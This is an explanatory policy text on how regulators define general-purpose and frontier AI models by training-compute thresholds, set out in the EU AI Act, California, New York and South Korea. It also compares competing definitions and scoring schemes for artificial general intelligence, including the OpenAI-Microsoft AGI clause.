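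Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the EU's threshold of 10²³ for general-purpose models, but neither reaches 10²⁵, where the EU presumes systemic risk, or 10²⁶, the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross 10²⁵ if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below 10²⁶.

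For mixture-of-experts models, P must be the number of parameters active for each token, because the others do no arithmetic for that token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active count gives the better estimate of its training compute, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Using the total count would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it.

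A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware use. The formula is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is the share of that speed actually used. In one of the European Commission's examples, an image generator is trained for 200,000 chip-hours. With a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation, the training takes about 10²³ FLOP.

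The Commission chose its threshold after estimating the training compute of eight models with very roughly a billion parameters each. It had proposed a lower threshold for consultation, but decided that the smallest models used to set it were research models from non-commercial groups and did not represent what the Act should cover. A small model can use more compute than a larger one if it is trained on much more data. One of the eight, a language model with 600 million parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which puts it above the threshold. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters, was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which puts it below. Applying recital 98's figure of a billion parameters instead would probably reverse both classifications.

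### Systemic risk and the 10²⁵ presumption

Article 51 of the Act places a general-purpose AI model in a stricter category, "with systemic risk", if the model has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It presumes a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change this threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives 10²⁵ FLOP and marks no amendment.

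Under the presumption, a provider has to estimate its compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, even though the model doesn't exist yet. It may argue that the model will fall short of the most advanced ones, but it must provide test results or forecasts as evidence. According to the Commission, safeguards are not a valid argument, because a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case, including testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft and attack.

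The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of business users. Exceeding the compute threshold is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the stricter category, but it determines which providers must first notify the Commission.

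The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard rather than a fixed level of ability. Better training methods lower the compute needed for a given ability, so Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary.

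Whether a model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP depends partly on what the provider counts. For this threshold, "cumulative" compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, which are training examples written by a model. If a company generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learned. For the lower threshold of 10²³, the provider counts only compute that directly contributed to changing the parameters. The European Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that used slightly more than 10²⁵.

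### The one-third rule for modified models

The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For the 8-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which corresponds to 5 trillion tokens of further training. A hospital group that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of medical text would use about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/15,000 of the original compute. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present. A company that reaches it has to document only its own changes and data, unless the original model has systemic risk. The modified model then also falls into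 that stricter category, and the company must meet all of the category's duties.

If a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this is about a seventh of the limit based on its actual compute, so companies that modify models have a good reason to ask how much compute was originally used.

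The rule also leaves a possible gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute. The second company is not a provider under the numerical test, and the first never crossed the threshold. The Commission could still rely on the wider test of significant change, or designate the model.

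### The 10²⁶ threshold in the United States and South Korea

American definitions mostly use a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The number comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, from which NIST also took its definition of generative AI. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

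*California SB 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. It must publish a report on the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

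The revenue test protects small companies, but it measures sales rather than resources. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, sell nothing, train a model using well over 10²⁶ operations, and still have only the lighter duties. The EU has no revenue test for its systemic-risk category. How the definitions apply to fine-tuning is less clear. A start-up that slightly modified somebody else's frontier model would have a frontier model, because the original training counts. But it would probably not be a frontier developer, because that definition refers to the computing power "the person has used".

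An earlier Californian bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed this case. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, as well as models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. For a model just above the main threshold, that is about 30% of the original training compute, close to the EU's one third, but the share shrinks as the original model's training compute grows.

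New York's RAISE Act started out closer to that bill. The original text, published by the New York State Senate, defined frontier models by both a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a method called "knowledge distillation". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a frontier model is now a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with no separate test for cost or distillation. Large developers are those with revenue above $500 million, as in California. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly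 in New York, and it exempts universities engaged in academic research.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. The decree adds two conditions: the system must use the most advanced technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. Developers can calculate training compute, but the other two conditions require judgement. The Act's duty applies to AI systems, although training compute is a property of models. If a product combines two models trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, someone has to decide whether to add the two figures, which would put the product over the threshold.

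| Rule | Category | Training compute | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | General-purpose AI model | Above 10²³ | Generates language, or images or video from text; generality decides exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate other models |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | Above 10²⁶ | Must be a foundation model; more duties above $500 million revenue |
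| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier model | Above 10²⁶ | As in California, with a link to New York |
| South Korean decree | AI system with safety duties | At least 10²⁶ | Most advanced technology; broad and serious risk |

California's definitions may change soon. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. Under state law, the department must consider thresholds in international standards, whether developers can know in advance that a rule covers them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. It must also align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purpose. Congress has not enacted one, but the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals each define the models they would cover.

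### Why general-purpose AI is not AGI

The EU defines a general-purpose AI model without reference to human performance. The model must perform many tasks competently, which is a much lower standard than performing them as well as a human can. Even the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's annex exceeds the numerical threshold of 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold by July 2025, and few people would call all of them AGI.

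General-purpose AI is easily confused with artificial general intelligence (AGI) because the names are similar. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, an online guide for people who write about AI policy, treats general-purpose AI as the less demanding term, one that could cover both GPT-4 and a future AGI. A comment below the guide quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who regretted the company's emphasis on the term AGI. He considered GPT-3 to be general AI but was not comfortable calling it AGI, "because we want human-level competence". An AGI would very probably be a general-purpose AI model, or a system built on one, and the EU duties would apply to it whether or not anyone had determined that it was AGI.

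In ordinary usage, a "frontier" model is among the most advanced of its time, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and later stopped being one. Under the Californian definition, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations remains a frontier model for as long as that number stays in the law, even if every competitor has overtaken it.

### Codes of practice and standards that use these categories

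The Act lets providers of general-purpose models use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, so a code currently serves much of the purpose that harmonised standards serve for high-risk systems. Independent experts submitted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of these models, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models are above the systemic-risk threshold.

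The Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission still draws on the Code when it assesses the methods of companies that haven't signed. Commitment 8, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses, requires a provider to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has no such task under the Code, but it probably does if its next model takes 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

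California gives standards a less direct role. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it incorporates national and international standards. The law doesn't specify which standards to use, but a developer that includes one must comply with what its framework says about it, and California can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### Compute as a first filter

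Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the main case for defining models by training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is currently the best metric for an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. It rises with capability and risk, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it, for example from the records of the company that rented out the chips. By contrast, capability tests need at least a partly trained model, user numbers exist only after release, and a parameter count doesn't reflect the amount of training data.

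Research on scaling links training compute to capability. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that an LLM's loss falls smoothly as training compute (C) grows, roughly as C⁻⁰·⁰⁵ if the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. Models with lower loss have generally done better on a wide range of tests. The relationship holds for models trained in similar ways and does not predict when a particular skill, such as writing malware, will appear.

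Training cost also rises with compute, so compute thresholds keep the heaviest duties away from small developers. Performing 10²³ FLOP takes about 56,000 chip-hours on the chips in the Commission's most recent hardware example, at 50% utilisation. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs around $110,000, which a small company can afford. At the same rate, 10²⁵ FLOP costs $11 million and 10²⁶ costs $110 million, before salaries and failed experiments. The lower EU threshold can therefore reach small firms, while the American and Korean ones apply only to developers with a great deal of money.

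Distillation is harder for a compute threshold to handle. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens written by a much larger model. The training takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the 10²³ threshold, although the small model may have gained much of the larger one's ability. The EU can still classify it as general-purpose under the exception for unusually capable models, but only if someone notices it. New York's original wording would have covered it automatically if the larger model was a frontier model.

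Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend that regulators use it to trigger notification and further tests, then use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A developer whose model is wrongly included then has to do some paperwork and an evaluation. Excluding a model by mistake is more serious because it may get no evaluation at all, and this is the better reason for keeping a power to designate models below the threshold. The EU mostly follows this approach, although its duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting apply as soon as a model enters the stricter category.

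Some of those affected accept compute only as a temporary criterion. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, prefers compute to the amount of data "for now", because data quality matters more than volume and providers already have to track compute for other purposes. It also asks for an optional route based on capabilities, but concedes that benchmarks quickly stop being useful and lack a standard method. The European Commission has said it may consider benchmarks in future when deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

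## Defining artificial general intelligence by performance across tasks

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are based on how many kinds of task a system can perform and how well it performs them, usually compared with people. These definitions don't depend on network design or training compute, so they apply to a transformer, a diffusion model such as LLaDA or a design that nobody has invented yet.

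Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. According to IBM, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised it with a book in 2007, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel wanted a contrast with "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess. One reason for setting the threshold at human level is economic. Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while AI that can do almost everything people do would be more like an increase in the number of workers.

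Researchers still disagree about what the comparison should include. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a topic overview, lists three disputes: whether AGI needs a body, whether it must learn from as few examples as people do, and whether replacing paid labour is the right test.

### General and narrow AI in ISO/IEC 22989

The official international definition of AGI avoids all three disputes because it requires very little. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AGI, or "general AI", as an AI system that handles a broad range of tasks "with a satisfactory level of performance" (entry 3.1.14). It defines narrow AI as a type of AI system "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem" (entry 3.1.24).

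The AGI definition does not mention people. The vocabulary defines performance as a "measurable result", but the AGI entry doesn't specify who decides what is satisfactory or how many tasks make a broad range. The entry for "task" gives classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction as examples, all of which are routine statistical operations. Read literally, the AGI entry could cover a statistics package that does all five reliably, though the committee surely did not intend this.

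Some systems are neither AGI nor narrow AI. An early chatbot that attempted everything and did most of it badly was not AGI, because its performance was unsatisfactory, and it was not narrow AI, because it was not focused on a specific problem. Classification can also depend on the product rather than the model inside it. A law firm's contract checker and a general office assistant may run on the same LLM, but the checker is narrow AI because the firm built it for one problem, while the assistant could be AGI in the ISO/IEC sense.

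According to a note to the AGI entry, people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform "all tasks that a human can perform". This includes physical tasks, because the entry for "task" covers physical actions such as moving through a physical space. A system that could write, calculate and plan better than anyone would therefore not qualify if it could not also do physical tasks such as changing a tyre.

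A standard that takes its definition of AGI from ISO/IEC 22989 gets only the weak sense of the term. Suppose a committee was thinking of a future system with human-level ability when it wrote that "the provider of an AGI system shall ensure that a trained operator can stop it at any time". Under the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, the rule could apply to an office assistant that summarises emails, drafts letters and translates. The assistant's maker might sincerely tell the public that AGI does not exist yet, because it was using the strong sense. A committee that wants the strong sense has to write it into its own definition. When ISO/IEC 22989 changes a definition borrowed from an older standard, it names the source and marks the wording as "modified", and the committee could do the same.

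Clause 5.2 of the vocabulary is titled "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI". In philosophy, strong AI is the idea that a suitably programmed computer would really understand things, and weak AI is the idea that it would only behave as if it did. General and narrow AI differ in the range of tasks they can perform, which a tester can observe. The vocabulary also separates understanding from task performance elsewhere, for example in a note explaining that "knowledge" in AI does not imply understanding.

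Readers easily mix up the two pairs of terms. The entry *artificial general intelligence* in Loterre, a French collection of research vocabularies, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition and lists "strong AI" as a synonym. A reader of that entry could conclude that a standard for AGI applies only to conscious machines, and therefore to no product on the market.

### Universal intelligence and the efficiency of learning

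Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the system being assessed, and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives the agent rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that simulates it. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.

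The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second would get 0.1125 + 0.0005 = 0.113 from the two, nearly all of it from the simpler one. Simulating a hospital ward would take a very long program, so success there would add almost nothing to the total, although a regulator would care about it far more than about success in a simple maze.

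This definition is the broadest, and it does not use human performance as a benchmark. It has two serious drawbacks as a standard. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The formula also ranks agents but does not set a score at which an agent counts as AGI. Researchers have tried to build practical versions, including José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which evaluates a system in automatically generated environments.

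François Chollet objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or by building knowledge into the program. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In outline, for each task the measure is

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

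averaged over the range. If two systems learn an unfamiliar board game to the same standard, one after 100 games and the other after a million, the first is far more intelligent in this sense, other things being equal. A test of playing strength would rate them the same.

Chollet's full formula is as hard to calculate as Legg and Hutter's, so the paper also introduced ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, so the agent has to discover both the goal and how to reach it. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

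AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. The 37-point gap came from the software around the model, so a definition based on this test would have to specify the whole system. The paper also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

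### The DeepMind grid

Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They treat performance and generality as separate scales, and place each system in a grid with rows for levels of performance and columns for narrow and general systems. A general system is one that can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills.

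| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people |

The chess program Stockfish is at level 5 in the narrow column. In 2023 the paper placed ChatGPT at level 1 in the general column, which it calls "Emerging AGI". A rule that uses this grid has to specify a level, because "AGI" alone could mean anything from a 2023 chatbot to a system that outperforms every human.

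The word "skilled" makes the standard much higher than it sounds. If 2% of adults can play the violin, the median violinist plays better than about 99% of all adults, and a Competent system has to match that violinist rather than the median adult. Todd defends this choice by arguing that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. A reader's comment below Todd's article raises a problem for any comparison with humans: people's ability depends heavily on their time and tools, so a percentile means little until the tester has fixed both. A mathematician with algebra software, for example, can do far more than the same mathematician with a pencil.

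A Competent AGI needs to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, so it may perform very poorly on some. Because the paper doesn't list the tasks, "most" has no fixed meaning, and two testers with different lists could put the same system at different levels.

### Ten abilities and a single score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that has at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It turns this definition into a test by listing abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests for people now follow this theory.

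The framework has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score". Each ability has several parts with their own weights. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2% each. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
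| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
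| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These are the only official scores. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed just GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

The definition describes tasks rather than listing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can give a system the tasks and grade its answers, using the best tests available at the time. Success on a particular data set is usually necessary but not enough, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase questions in case the developer trained its model on them. Using task descriptions should help the definition outlast any one benchmark, but two honest graders may arrive at different total scores.

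Most of the points GPT-5 lost were for sight, sound or memory. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives some of the results behind the scores. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-5 got 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9% and the earlier GPT-4o got 43.8%. Leading models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when the puzzles were given as text instead of pictures, so their weakness was probably more in perception than in reasoning. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of questions. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

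The zero for memory storage reflects a strict view of what counts. A model can seem to remember last week's work if the product feeds old conversations back to it, and it can avoid factual mistakes by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide a real weakness, because over days or weeks a long transcript becomes unwieldy and requires a lot of computation. A standards committee might reasonably disagree, since a hospital whose product reliably recalls a patient's allergy has little reason to care whether the fact is stored in the model's parameters or in a database.

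Using human tests on machines raises a deeper difficulty. An intelligence test for people can be short because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who solves calculus problems can almost certainly plan a trip. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, points out that these correlations may be quite different in AI. A machine could therefore pass the tasks chosen to test each ability but fail related tasks that the test left out. The battery's breadth reduces this risk but can't remove it.

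The pass mark is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents mastery of all the abilities tested, which is more than a college degree requires, so many graduates would fall short. Despite her general intelligence, a deaf historian would lose most of the points for auditory processing.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

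Adding up ten scores lets a system make up for a severe weakness with strengths elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores beside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine them. With n abilities and a score sᵢ for each, the formula is

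AGI_p = ((1/n) Σᵢ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much high scores can offset low ones. With p = 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and p = 0 gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
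| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The 58% comes from the first release of the GPT-5 scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues later lowered it to 57%. GPT-5 can therefore be more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way there on nearly the same test results, depending on the rule for combining scores. The rule also affects how much an improvement counts. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30% of the available points, the ordinary average would rise by 3 points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

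The stricter results need caution. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant. GPT-5's score of 16% depends on that constant and would halve if the constant were a thousand times smaller. Fourati also notes that the 24% is closer than the 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of Chollet's puzzles, where two settings of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support for the stricter results, because the comparison involves few models and different tests would have given different figures. The objection to averaging is still sound, so a rule that used the AGI Score would need a minimum for each ability as well as a minimum total.

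### Economic definitions and the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition appeals because it concerns the effect many people care about, and because work is a harder test to prepare for than an exam. Nils Nilsson's employment test, a similar but older proposal, would have machines do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay.

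The charter's wording is ambiguous. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most working hours or most wages. Suppose that physical jobs account for 60% of a country's working hours but office jobs earn 60% of its wages. An AI that outperformed people at every office job but could not do physical jobs would outperform them at most work measured by wages, but not by hours. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best in each trade. In a countersuit against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) described AGI more loosely as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning work.

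For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and received rights to its technology, but those rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Their 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the trial between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The contract's definition of AGI is almost word for word the charter's, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

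A later agreement, made in 2023, reportedly replaced this with a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report on the agreement by the news site The Information. According to that report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The systems would not need to have earned this amount already. Some accounts, including Keep the Future Human, give the figure as revenue, which would be far easier to reach.

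A profit test sets a precise threshold, but profit depends on much besides a system's ability. A price war could keep a very capable system below the threshold, and cheaper chips could lift a weaker one above it without any change to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow products, such as the iPhone, can earn billions too. The test made some sense as a way to divide profits between investors, but it would be a poor guide to which systems need safety rules.

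In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft (2025) listed what depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive place of OpenAI's programming interface on Microsoft's cloud service, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
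- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 in any case, and would include models made after AGI.

The announcement did not name the panel's members or set out a test for them to apply. Using an outside panel did remove a conflict of interest, though, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it.

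In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition was unchanged. Two months later they removed its main consequences. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue to 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. The companies had strong reasons to define AGI carefully, but they used calendar dates instead. Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" instead, at a press briefing that September.

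### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions differ in breadth, in which people they compare systems to, in which kinds of task count, and in whether a system must demonstrate an ability or only have it. Keep the Future Human sets the strictest standard for comparison with humans. Its "full" AGI must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. The essay calls weaker grades of general-purpose AI "human-competitive" and "expert-competitive".

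| Definition | Breadth | Human yardstick | Kind of task | Shown or potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC definition | Broad range | None | Cognitive or physical | Measured performance |
| ISO/IEC note | All human tasks | "A human" | Cognitive or physical | Ability to perform |
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments | None | Anything with a reward | Expected reward |
| Chollet | A chosen range | None in the formula | Mainly cognitive | Ability to learn new skills |
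| DeepMind, Competent AGI | Most cognitive tasks | Median skilled adult | Cognitive | Shown in tests |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities | Well-educated adult | Cognitive | Shown in tests |
| Keep the Future Human, full AGI | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Top experts | Cognitive | Ability to perform and learn |
| OpenAI charter | Most valuable work | "Humans" | Economic | Outperforming people |
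| Reported profit test | Not specified | None | Economic | Ability to earn |

The last column matters most for the timing of a rule. The DeepMind paper counts performance in tests, even if nobody has put the system to work, so a developer could find out before release that its system qualified. The charter is less clear about whether a system "outperforms" people if it could do most jobs but has not yet done any. Todd argues that AGI does not exist until someone has built the software it needs, in reply to some enthusiasts who say existing models already have the intelligence for AGI and lack only the right software around them. His view seems right for a product standard, because an auditor can test only a system that exists, but it is less satisfactory for a rule meant to give early warning, since the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra show how much an adapter can change a model's score.

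Two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical system that is excellent at written work but can barely process sound. For each of the ten abilities, it gives the system's points on the AGI Score and its percentile among skilled adults. For simplicity, each ability is treated as one group of tasks.

| Ability | Points out of 10 | Percentile among skilled adults |
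|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10 | 99 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 95 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10 | 80 |
| Working memory | 9 | 70 |
| Long-term memory storage | 8 | 60 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 9 | 75 |
| Visual processing | 7 | 55 |
| Auditory processing | 1 | 10 |
| Speed | 6 | 40 |

Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, the system scores 80% and is not an AGI. On the DeepMind grid it is a Competent AGI, because it reaches the 50th percentile in eight of ten groups, which counts as "most". It is not an Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile in only three. The geometric mean of its points is 70% and the harmonic mean is 49%, so scoring it by either mean would place it further from AGI on the same test results.

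The two definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Another system might score 100% on the ten abilities but perform worse than the median professional at auditing accounts, drafting contracts, designing bridges and most other skilled work. Hendrycks and colleagues would still count it as an AGI, because they deliberately leave specialist know-how out of their test. On the DeepMind grid, it would not reach even the Competent level if the tester's list consisted mainly of such professional tasks.

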